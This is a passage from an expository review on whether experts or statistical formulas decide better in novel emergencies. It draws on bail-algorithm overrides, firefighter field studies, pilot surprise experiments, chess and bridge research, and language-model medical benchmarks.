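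The same equation also shows how a novel emergency could change the ranking. If the recorded facts lost most of their value, so that even the best formula reached only 0.2, the same expert would need a *C* of just 0.1 to match it. A broken-leg cue would supply that kind of insight. The expert would then outperform the formula without having become any better, because both would be predicting badly and a small amount of extra knowledge would be enough.

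Formulas also have sensible weights, though these can be crude. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in the 1970s that equal weights, and even random ones, do well as long as each fact counts in the right direction, because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rise and fall together. Suppose two facts are measured on the same scale and have a correlation of 0.3. If the ideal weight on the first is twice that on the second, a formula with equal weights still has a correlation of 0.97 with the ideal one. Precise weights do help a little. In the 136 studies, weighted formulas did better than plain sums of raw scores.

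Grove and Meehl use this result to defend formulas against changing conditions, arguing that when the ideal weights differ a great deal between two populations, equal weights usually transfer better than weights tuned to either one. Kuncel and colleagues agree, except when a fact's weight changes from positive to negative. In the example above, if the second fact came to count against the outcome instead of for it, the correlation between the equal-weight formula and the ideal one would fall from 0.97 to 0.41. Kuncel and colleagues say that nobody has observed such a reversal in the research on hiring. But the qualities that make a good manager have stayed much the same for decades, so this finding doesn't rule out a reversal when an aircraft is damaged or a disease is unknown.

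A correlation can also miss a dangerous error, because it does not measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. In the simplified example of the burned hills, the fire added 24 mm to the runoff from every storm that would have produced runoff before. A formula from before the fire would underestimate every flood, but it would still rank those storms perfectly, and its correlation with the true runoff would be 1. This error matters more to an emergency manager, who has to know how high the water will come, than to an admissions office, which mostly needs a formula to rank applicants.

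### When experts may override

In most of these studies the expert and the formula worked separately, but in practice the expert often sees the formula's advice and decides whether to follow it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how this discretion affects bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A points-based algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could depart from the recommendation for any reason. Over three and a half years, 62 judges overrode it in 18% of 37,855 cases. They rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

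A strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the judge's results with what would have happened if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. They extrapolated from judges who released nearly everyone with similar scores. This works because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

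Judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm.

The successful judges overrode the formula no more often than the others, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. They had similar years of experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts outside the formula, although the evidence for this is less firm. In a survey, they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and they jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing the case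 of another defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

This is probably the best evidence that some experts can improve on a formula by overriding it, but it is hard to use. Angelova and colleagues had hundreds of cases per judge on average, yet their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the top 10% reliably. A fire captain or pilot may face only one truly new emergency in a career, so no comparable record of their overrides could exist.

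Judges also sometimes follow or reject advice for reasons other than its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain, but misconduct hardly changed. Officials in a disaster may similarly prefer whichever choice is easier to defend afterwards.

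Whether experts beat a formula also depends on how good the formula is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on criminal courts and call the comparisons mixed. In one study, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. A machine-learning model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another study, judges made fewer errors than the Public Safety Assessment, a simple risk score that many American courts use. The score recommended cash bail too often.

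Studies of sales planners provide better evidence on which overrides help. Many companies produce forecasts with software and let planners adjust them, "ostensibly to take into account exceptional circumstances" (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009). In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain. Planners had adjusted 75% of them on average, and 91% at a food manufacturer, so exceptional circumstances can hardly explain all the adjustments.

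Excluding one company, a retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 points. Large adjustments tended to improve the forecasts, while small ones made little difference and sometimes made them worse. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners make large adjustments only when they have reliable information about a coming event, because managers will notice if a big change goes wrong. Grove and Meehl recommend a similarly high threshold for overriding a formula.

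The direction of the adjustments also mattered. More than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts. If the planners had made only their downward adjustments, the improvement would have been over 20 points. The later analysis in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* found the same bias.

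At the retailer, upward adjustments appeared to double the error, from 32% to 65%. But the planners were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and by that standard a figure above expected sales was not a mistake. The company had never defined what it was forecasting. The same confusion could arise in an emergency. An official who evacuates a town at a 20% chance of flooding may accept the forecast and consider 20% too high a risk.

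Overrides ought to be most useful in a sudden disruption, but neither dataset covers one on the scale of the 2020 pandemic. The sales study appeared in 2007. The bail data end on 16 March 2020, when the city suspended its algorithm because the pandemic had ended in-person interviews. So when conditions changed most, the judges had no recommendation to override. If a crisis cuts off the information a formula needs, a person may have to decide, however accurate the formula normally is.

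### How far the results apply to emergencies

The comparisons mostly use cases similar to those the formula was built on, as when next year's parolees resemble last year's. The options are also fixed in advance (release or detain, admit or reject), so experts get no credit for thinking of another. The meta-analysis also excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to make a prediction but the formula had to predict every case. This was fair to the formula, since clinicians could have skipped the hardest cases. But knowing when not to trust a prediction is part of what people hope for from an expert in an unfamiliar situation.

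The experts in these studies were largely free of time pressure. Wittman's psychiatrists held a conference, and the college counsellors in Sarbin's study interviewed every student. The bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied came closest to working under time pressure, since they usually decide from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. But the researchers did not compare hurried decisions with slower ones, so the results can't show whether haste widened the gap between the judges and the formula.

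Grove and Meehl answer 17 objections to formulas, several of which are close to the objection that such studies are too artificial to count. Some clinicians say that a formula from elsewhere may not suit their own patients. Grove and Meehl reply that it would have to lose a great deal of accuracy before it fell to the clinicians' level. Clinicians also trained somewhere else, so their habits may suit the new patients no better. Another objection is that the clinicians in the studies never learned from their mistakes, and Grove and Meehl answer that most working clinicians don't either. When Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback on 861 cases, the judges still did not come near the accuracy of a simple formula with four equally weighted variables.

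Some artificial features even favour people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in laboratory studies of crime prediction see only consistent and relevant facts. Real judges have to pick those facts out of police reports, victims' statements and much else. The setting of Wittman's study was hardly artificial, because the psychiatrists were giving prognoses for their own hospital's patients at a regular conference.

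Grove and Meehl also discuss the objection that formulas go out of date as the world changes. They treat this as an empirical question, and note that the same changes will mislead clinicians, who also learned from past experience how much weight to give each factor. When there is good reason to think that a major change has affected a formula, they advise running new studies and updating it. They estimate that a clinic could check a formula after a few hundred cases. This approach works well for a clinic, and perhaps for a pandemic after its first weeks, but it can't help a crew that has one aircraft and two minutes to act.

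Kuncel and colleagues propose a quicker solution, which is to have an expert supply new weights when a job has changed so much that the old equation no longer fits. They argue that an equation using those weights would still predict better than the expert would case by case. They infer this from results like Goldberg's and did not test it under changed conditions. It seems plausible where many similar decisions follow one another, as when a hospital must sort hundreds of patients with a new disease, because the equation would apply the same weights to every case. That consistency is no advantage in a single decision.

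Grove and Meehl's case against reasoning from causes applies mainly to the social sciences. They say accurate prediction from a causal theory requires a fairly complete theory, access to its variables and instruments that measure them well. In their view, no social science meets any of these conditions, but the approach has some plausibility in sciences such as astronomy and chemistry. Engineers understand an aircraft far better than anyone understands a parolee. On Flight 72, the theory of flight was sound but the measurements failed.

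## Field studies of experts deciding under pressure

Psychologists who wanted to know how people decide in seconds had to look beyond clinics and courts, and in the 1980s some of them turned to firefighting. They studied how fire commanders manage to decide at all with so little time, without comparing them to statistical formulas.

### The fireground interviews

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to build decision aids for battlefield command. The officers averaged 23 years of experience, and all had at least 12. Each described at least one emergency that was unusual or had tested them as a commander. The researchers collected 32 incidents: 29 fires, two rescues and a gas leak. They counted one enormous fire at an oil pumping station as three incidents.

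Each interview lasted about two hours. The officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then put the events on a timeline and went through it, asking what the officer had noticed, what the goal was and what else the officer might have done. They were looking for decision points, moments when more than one course of action was open, but these were hard to find because officers seldom felt that they had chosen anything. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* recounts that the first chief Klein interviewed denied making decisions and claimed to follow a protocol, then admitted that the protocol wasn't written down. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a novice might foolishly have tried, or suggested one themselves.

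They ended up with 156 decision points, which they sorted by how the officer had arrived at the action.

| | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation and acted | 10 | 117 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Devised an option for an unfamiliar situation | 4 | 7 |
| **All decisions** | **22** | **134** |
| Decisions that took under a minute | 6 | 116 |

Officers relied on recognition in 81% of the decisions, compared options in fewer than 12%, and made 78% in under a minute. The commanders usually considered only one option. Klein and colleagues had expected them to save time by weighing only two, and had thought this a radical idea. Klein (2008) recalls that other research groups independently concluded that people were not generating and comparing options.

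The times are rough estimates, because many officers said only that they had acted "immediately", which the researchers recorded as under a minute. They also cover only the choice of action and leave out the work of figuring out what was going on, which Klein and colleagues consider the most important part of many decisions.

### How a recognition-primed decision works

Klein and colleagues called their explanation the recognition-primed decision model. In its later form it has these steps:

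1. The commander recognises the situation as a familiar type. The type is usually a blend of many similar fires. Only three decisions in the study drew on one particular past event, as when a commander saw a billboard above a burning building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and moved the crowd back.
2. Recognition brings to mind the signs worth watching, realistic goals, a usual response, and expectations about what should happen next.
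3. If events contradict those expectations, the commander looks for more information and reassesses the situation.
4. If events fit, the commander may imagine carrying out the usual response, or may simply act.
5. If the imagined response works, the commander gives the order. If it has a flaw, the commander adjusts it or turns to the next response that comes to mind.

The commander judges each option on its own, never ranking it against the others, and the crew carries out the first one that is good enough.

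One officer described leading a crew, as a captain, into the ground floor of a house that showed smoke but no flames from outside. They saw flames shooting up in an adjoining room and took them for the source of an ordinary fire, but water did not cool the room as expected. It stayed unusually hot and was also unusually quiet. The captain had no idea what was wrong but ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement, directly below them. The captain credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think the captain was responding to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

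The captain noticed the anomaly but could not explain it. Noticing it was enough because the crew could leave, which was a safe response to almost any cause. An aircraft crew in flight has no equivalent response, so noticing that something is wrong may help them much less.

A rescue from a highway overpass shows the last two steps. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. The commander first thought of the standard harness, but it fastened from the front, and turning the woman over would have endangered her and the crew. A standard strap had the same problem, and the commander could not think of another way to use it that was simple enough. The commander then thought of the belt firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fastens from behind. This all took less than a minute. But ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat,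 and the woman slipped through and fell. Luckily, a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

The commander had found an unusual use for a familiar tool in seconds and had foreseen the trouble with the harness, which tests confirmed the next day, but had not considered the size of the belt when imagining the rescue.

### Nurses who noticed infections early

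Kahneman and Klein's example of the neonatal nurses comes from a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. The nurses noticed infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how they knew. The researchers asked them about specific incidents and compiled a list of the signs they had noticed, a few of which were the opposite of those in adults. Crandall and another colleague confirmed the list with nurses at a second hospital and turned it into a training programme, which spread widely among nurses.

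Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same kind of interview to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20% to 40% of the babies who develop it. She interviewed 14 highly experienced nurses and five with one to three years in intensive care. Their accounts amounted to something close to a written rule. If a baby has one or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling abdomen, the nurse should watch for more. If a baby has two or more of these signs along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour, the nurse should usually call a doctor or the charge nurse. Any late sign, such as a hard abdomen, is an emergency.

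A new nurse can follow such a rule, and so could a computer if someone entered the signs. The nurses' skill therefore supports Grove and Meehl's point that an expert's observations can go into a formula. A person would still need to judge some of the signs, such as the look of the baby, which is on Militello's list.

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups of nurses. She suggests that two years may be long enough to learn the skill, or that the newer nurses were not new enough to show a difference. The result is some evidence, though weak because one group had only five people, against the idea that only a long career produces this kind of judgment.

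Neither study can show how accurate the nurses were. Militello asked each nurse for a hunch that had been wrong and a case the nurse had missed, but we can't tell from one example of each how often they happen. False alarms could be common. She notes that nearly every early sign is likely to appear at some point during a baby's stay, while at most 7.7% of babies admitted to intensive care develop the disease. Research on adult patients has the same gap. *Nurses' Perceptions of Their Non‐Technical Skills*, a systematic review, cites eleven papers in which senior nurses used intuition to recognise that a patient was deteriorating, and stresses that this is valuable when the vital signs are normal. These are the nurses' own accounts, and nurses can easily forget patients who worried them and then stayed well.

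The nurses were also dealing with a familiar problem. Infection is a constant danger in neonatal care, and they knew the signs from experience, although the textbooks did not list them.

### Building and replacing an explanation

The captain in the burning house could leave without knowing what was wrong. When people can't leave, they have to find a better explanation, a process field researchers call sensemaking. Klein later helped develop a theory of this process, the Data/Frame theory, which Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, lists among Klein's main contributions. A frame is a person's current explanation, and it directs their attention to some facts and away from others. When a fact doesn't fit, the person can extend the frame, explain the fact away or look for a new frame.

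In one of the fireground cases, the commander's understanding of the fire changed twice. The commander arrived at an apartment building expecting burning rubbish in the basement, but found flames climbing the laundry chute. Commanders attack a fire in a vertical shaft from above, so this one sent a hose to the second floor, still thinking the crew could contain the fire. Then smoke appeared under the roof at the front of the building. The commander concluded that the fire had climbed to the fourth floor and spread along the ceiling, called for more crews, and switched from putting out the fire to getting people out. The front staircase, which had hardly mattered before, now had to stay clear. Klein and colleagues counted three to five such shifts in most incidents.

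Commanders can also hold on to a frame for too long. Klein and colleagues mention a tendency to keep fighting a fire after it would be wiser to give up the building. Later researchers call it "dysfunctional momentum" when crews continue with a failing plan despite warning signs. The theory describes both outcomes but gives no rate for either, so it can't predict whether an expert in a new emergency will find the right explanation or keep the wrong one. In the apartment building, each new explanation was also a familiar one, since fires often climb shafts and spread under ceilings.

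### Memory, selection and missing scores

The captain told the story of the house fire ten years after it happened, and Klein and colleagues printed two versions of it. In the main text, the floor collapsed within a minute of the crew's evacuation. In the appendix, the captain was still inside because one firefighter seemed to be missing, and he jumped out of a window when the floor of the next room gave way. Both versions include the heat and the quiet, but they differ on how much time the warning gave the crew. Most of the accounts were given sooner after the event, since 19 of the 32 incidents had happened within the previous year.

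People may not be able to report how they made a decision, even when the memory is fresh. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little insight into the causes of their own behaviour. Klein and colleagues replied that they had asked officers what they saw, heard and thought at particular moments, rather than simply asking why they acted. They had also looked first for rules and comparisons, but the officers firmly denied using any, so it is unlikely that the officers were just trying to please the interviewers. Some officers may still have compared two options in a few seconds and forgotten doing so, in which case the researchers would have counted the decision as recognition. The researchers also did not formally check whether different coders would sort the decisions in the same way, because coding a single incident took three to seven hours.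 They presented their results as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

The officers chose memorable incidents. Klein and colleagues reply that difficult cases should have led commanders to compare options more often, which makes the rarity of such comparisons more striking. This is a good defense of the findings on how commanders decide, but the selection is a bigger problem for judging how well they decide, because false alarms are seldom memorable.

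Klein and colleagues wrote that their concern was the process and "not the correctness of the decisions", though they found errors of judgment in some cases. Kahneman and Klein defend using peer opinion to identify experts in such fields, as long as the opinion reflects something objective, such as how far a fire spread before the captain controlled it. They also reject the idea that field researchers only celebrate experts. They say the movement came together because of a disaster in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, one of the US Navy's most technologically advanced ships, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner.

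The studies also did not compare the commanders with a machine. ShadowBox Training, a company that Klein heads, argues that methods based on listing and scoring options fail under time pressure because they take people much longer than a minute. But a computer can score thousands of options in a second if someone has given it the right information and a way to judge them. The speed of recognition is therefore a reason to prefer it to slow human analysis, but not to a machine.

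Researchers in this tradition have mostly asked how technology could help experts. Klein and colleagues predicted in 1988 that under time pressure, decision aids that propose options would go unused or make performance worse, while aids that give a clearer picture of the situation would improve performance. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions the "rationalistic" methods that defence organisations often use when they adopt AI, and recommends studying AI where people actually work with it. Militello (2026) describes using cognitive analysis to design teams of people and autonomous systems. Both are about fitting the machine to the expert's work, which leaves open whether the expert or the machine should decide when they disagree.

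### How many of the emergencies were new

In the model, familiarity makes decisions fast, so it matters how many of the incidents were unfamiliar. Klein and colleagues classed 12 of the 32 incidents as primarily non-routine, a label that could cover a familiar kind of fire in which several things went wrong. Their interview guide included a question about how many similar incidents the officer had handled, but they published no summary of the answers.

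The tanker fire in their collection is typical in that the chief had never dealt with one, but most of its parts were familiar. The chief found an overturned truck full of jet fuel burning on a motorway ramp, with a second tanker about fifty feet away. Within about half a minute, the chief had seen that the tank had split lengthwise, which made an explosion less likely, and had learned from the injured driver what the truck was carrying. The chief then called for foam and had the crews set up protective streams of water before they approached. When burning fuel got into the sewers and a drain exploded, the chief recognised that this was too much for one commander and called another alarm.

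Counting decisions is more useful here than counting incidents. Excluding the pumping station incident, commanders had to devise an option for an unfamiliar situation in only 7 of 134 decisions. They made all seven in under five minutes, and three of them in under one. Three more decisions began when events didn't match the expected pattern, as in the burning house. These ten or so decisions are the study's closest examples of choices that were both novel and fast, and nobody knows how many were right.

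The pumping station was the one plainly novel emergency. A tank of oil had ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, with flames more than 50 feet high. The site had no water and very little foam. Fire chiefs from six small towns had never seen anything like it, and Klein and colleagues write that they were "reduced to the level of novices". The chiefs spent two days trying to work out what to do, then stopped for a third day to plan. Recognition accounted for 10 of the 22 decisions there, compared with 117 of 134 elsewhere.

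This fire is the study's most relevant case for the claim about novel emergencies. ShadowBox Training sets it aside as untypical and not very relevant to training, which is reasonable for a company that prepares people for likely emergencies. It is only one fire, though, and the researchers rated 19 of its 22 decisions at the two lowest levels of time pressure. The chiefs had time to deliberate and still made little progress. They contained the fire after a week, largely because they brought in consultants who had experience with fires of that size and immediately saw what to do.

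## Experiments that add surprise, new rules or a time limit

In a flight simulator or a laboratory, researchers can give many experts the same problem and change one thing, such as whether they expect it, whether the usual rules apply, or how long they have. Nobody could rerun the pumping-station fire with better-prepared chiefs. But these experiments are less realistic than field studies, since pilots in a simulator know they are not in danger.

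### Pilots surprised by a familiar emergency

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they usually know what is coming. In 2013 Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies first in the form they knew from training and then in an unfamiliar form. When surprised, the pilots had substantial difficulty applying procedures they had learned and took longer to respond. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, so they designed an experiment that included this check.

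Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle. Surprise is a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, while startle is a more physical reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. A slow, quiet failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 7,000 flying hours each, first practised recovering from stalls in a moving simulator. Each pilot then went through the same stall twice. A simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator trimmed the nose upwards without the pilot's knowledge. In one run, the researchers had told the pilots that a stall would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, the pilots believed they had moved on to a different study, about illusions of movement, and just as the stall began, the experimenter asked them to rate their nausea on a scale posted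 low in the cockpit, away from the displays. The order of the two runs varied between pilots.

The researchers scored each recovery on four criteria, taken from the procedure the pilots had just practised.

| Criterion | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle before using the controls firmly | 55% | 30% |
| Pushed the nose down before making strong roll or rudder inputs | 80% | 30% |
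| Lowered and raised the nose without setting off further stall warnings | 50% | 25% |
| Used the trim to help bring the nose down | 45% | 15% |

The pilots together met 46 criteria out of a possible 80 when they expected the stall and 20 when they did not. Fourteen pilots did worse when surprised, six did equally well and none did better. Their first response took 4.1 seconds when they were surprised and 2.0 when they were not, though some of the delay probably came from looking away from the displays. Their anxiety ratings hardly differed between the two runs, so fear is unlikely to explain the results. One pilot reported that he "had to think for a moment and regain control". In terms of the Data/Frame theory, the pilots had to replace a wrong explanation of what was happening before they could use what they knew.

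All the pilots recovered safely, and they lost only about 185 feet more altitude on average when the stall was unexpected. They had also had little practice, and many missed criteria even when they expected the stall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the surprise might have affected fully trained pilots less.

The pilots had practised stalls in the same simulator shortly before, so the experiment measures the effect of surprise without novelty. That effect was large. An automatic stall-recovery system cannot be surprised, so it would have responded the same way in both runs as long as its sensors worked. This supports automating responses to emergencies that are sudden but well understood, but it is little evidence about emergencies for which nobody has written a procedure.

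### Practising for failures nobody has practised

Much the same team later tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Another 20 airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them had little recent experience with. They practised handling uneven thrust after an engine or rudder failure. Ten knew before each exercise what would fail and repeated the same failures in blocks. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the failures, their timing and the wind kept changing. This second group took longer to identify the problems during practice.

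All the pilots then faced a flight that combined several failures. The right engine gradually lost power on take-off. The left engine briefly faltered, and later the rudder lost 80% of its effect. The pilots had practised the failures separately but had to work out for themselves how to land.

The difficulty came from the physics of flying slowly. The force on a control surface is roughly proportional to the square of the airspeed:

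force ∝ *v*².

At 80 knots the controls have only about 38% of the force they have at 130 knots, the normal speed for the circuit. A pilot who slows to land, as usual, may no longer be able to counter the pull of the stronger engine, and adding power on that engine increases the pull. The pilot can instead land fast, or come in steeply with little power.

Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with only two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight in the predictable group, four came down somewhere else and four lost control in the air, one of them just under three minutes into the flight. Three pilots in this group added power when they lost control of the roll.

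This is the closest of these experiments to a novel emergency. The landing problem was partly new, the aircraft was hard to control, and the pilots had only minutes. Experience with the separate parts transferred to the new combination, but mainly for pilots who had to work out what was wrong during practice. The study was also small, and the pilots were tested right after practice, so the advantage might fade within weeks.

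The benefit also did not extend to a fault unrelated to uneven thrust. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and both groups took about two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference between them. Varied practice apparently taught the pilots how thrust, speed and control interact, rather than how to handle surprises in general. The airspeed result is consistent with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's argument in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* that rehearsing particular scenarios is not enough to protect pilots from surprise, since nobody can know in advance what the surprise will be.

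Training may change how much time pressure people feel, so the same deadline in an experiment may not affect everyone equally. Landman (2023) compared pilots who had trained by bringing on stalls themselves, and so had felt them develop, with pilots who had trained by recovering at once from a stall already under way. In a surprise test, the first group recovered less aggressively but reported significantly more time pressure.

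### When expertise gets in the way

The knowledge the pilots needed still applied. Other researchers have changed tasks so that experts' knowledge misleads them, which is closer to what happens when a mechanism changes.

Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg (1989) asked expert and novice bridge players to play under altered rules. Players adjusted quickly to superficial changes, such as new names for the suits. A deeper change affected who starts each round. Normally the player of the winning card starts the next round, but under the new rule the player of the lowest card did. This disrupted the experts' play more than the novices', because the experts' plans for a hand relied on the old rule and the novices' simpler play did not. The experts eventually recovered.

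The experts started from a much higher level, so their performance could drop more than the novices' without becoming worse. But the larger drop shows that an expert's usual lead over a novice is a poor guide to their lead after the rules change. Similarly, a formula's accuracy before a change may be a poor guide to its accuracy afterward.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed chess players a position that could be won under the normal rules by a well-known sequence or by a shorter, less familiar one, and asked for the shortest win. Many strong players found the familiar sequence and missed the shorter one, although players of similar strength could find it when the familiar sequence was not available. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares relevant to the solution they had already found. Psychologists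 call this the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind and prevents people from seeing a better one.

The familiar sequence reduced the performance of ordinary experts to about that of players three standard deviations weaker. But the stronger the players were, the less it affected them, which seems to conflict with the bridge results. A likely reason is that the rules of chess hadn't changed, so a master who examined the position further could still find the short win, while some of the bridge experts' deeper knowledge depended on rules that no longer applied. If so, greater expertise should help in an emergency that only looks familiar, as long as the underlying mechanism is the same, but it could make the first few decisions worse when the mechanism has changed.

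The chess players sincerely but mistakenly believed that they were considering other moves, which also suggests a problem with relying on experts to question themselves. A fire commander who is told to keep an open mind might make the same mistake.

### Chess against the clock

Chess is convenient for studying time limits without novelty because players have ratings, the rules stay fixed and the clock is part of the game. Results are mixed on whether stronger players' performance drops less under time pressure.

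Calderwood, Klein and Crandall (1988) compared moves from normal chess games with moves from speed games, in which players had only seconds per move. Haste lowered the quality of weaker players' moves more than masters' moves. The recognition-primed decision model predicts this, since recognition is fast and masters can recognize more. Gobet and Herbert Simon reached a similar conclusion in 1996 from games in which world champion Garry Kasparov played several strong opponents at once. He had far less time per move than usual but played only slightly below his normal strength.

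Frenk van Harreveld, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Han van der Maas (2007) studied games from an internet chess server and world championship matches. They found that the difference between two players' ratings predicted the winner less well as time limits became tighter. They concluded that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones. Jerad Moxley and colleagues (2012) likewise found that experts and less skilled players both improved on their first idea when they had time to deliberate, on both easy and hard problems.

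Some of the conflict may come from what the researchers measured. One serious blunder can lose a game, so a master could usually make better moves than weaker opponents in fast games and still lose more often than in slow ones. Kasparov's opponents in the simultaneous games were also under less time pressure than he was, which makes his results impressive but hard to compare with games where both players hurry.

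The studies suggest that experts retain much of their skill under time pressure in a familiar domain but lose the part that depends on deliberation. A novel emergency calls for more deliberation. Chess programs are stronger than the best human players in both fast and slow games.

### Medical questions with a misleading clue

In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) used the Einstellung effect to compare people directly with language models. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, each designed to prompt a habitual answer that is wrong.

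One question describes a patient who takes a blood thinner and has become less alert. Doctors learn to suspect bleeding in the brain and order a scan. But this patient was born without a brain, so such bleeding is impossible, and the right answer is to find out more about the patient. In other questions, a test result is just past the usual threshold for treatment, but something else about the patient means that the threshold does not apply. About half the questions include the option of seeking more information. The questions require only knowledge that a new medical graduate should have, so mistakes should mostly reflect inflexible thinking rather than ignorance.

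Five physicians averaged 66% on Kim and colleagues' test, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 52% and most models scored below 50%. Several models also invented facts. Asked about a patient whose blood pressure could not be measured in the usual place, OpenAI's o1 recommended a special forehead cuff, which does not exist.

These scores come from models available by December 2024 and are out of date. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to newer models that reason at length before answering. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 75%. Its score and those of three other models did not differ significantly from the physicians' average, which was uncertain because there were only five physicians (95% confidence interval 55% to 75%). The newer models' training data may also have included some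 of the questions, since Kim and colleagues had put them online. The models in this second study are now several generations old too.

Shidara and colleagues looked separately at 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. The physicians averaged 36% on these, while Claude 4.1 Opus was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%. They take this as evidence that strong models can avoid mistakes that people tend to make. The comparison favours the models, though, because the researchers chose questions that the physicians had done badly on. Anyone whose mistakes were unrelated to the physicians' would do better than the physicians on them.

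In the original study, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20 questions, almost the same as its 52% on the whole test. Questions that were hard for physicians were apparently no harder than usual for the model. People and models were making different mistakes, so agreement between them would be better evidence than either answer alone.

How often misleading clues cause a model to err also depends on the test. An earlier experiment by Bedi and colleagues changed the answer options in medical questions, and the accuracy of some models fell from 80% to 42%, according to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*. Accuracy fell much less for models built for reasoning. But in the same month that improved mARC-QA scores showed models reaching the physicians' level on 100 questions, *MedEinst* (2026) found that leading models diagnosed ordinary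 cases accurately but were still severely susceptible to familiar patterns that pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

Experienced physicians got a third of the questions wrong, even though the questions required only basic knowledge and Kim and colleagues had designed them to exploit the weaknesses of machines. The physicians had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds each, which may have pushed them towards habitual answers. The researchers did not test anyone with more time, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes came from haste.

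### Easy questions asked again and again

In an emergency, a system has to be right the first time and in the version of the problem that actually occurs. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) test this kind of reliability with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants with small changes, such as new names or a different layout.

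Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, 16 answers in total. If *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six, the score for the family is

∏ⱼ C(*c*ⱼ, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *n*. Suppose a model makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family. For the question with the mistake, the fraction is 5/15, so the score for the whole family drops to 33%.

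The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the strict score, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. If its errors had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would have given it a strict score of only about 70%. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Letting it try four times raised its accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points, so an operator who checked one of its wrong answers by asking again would usually get the same mistake.

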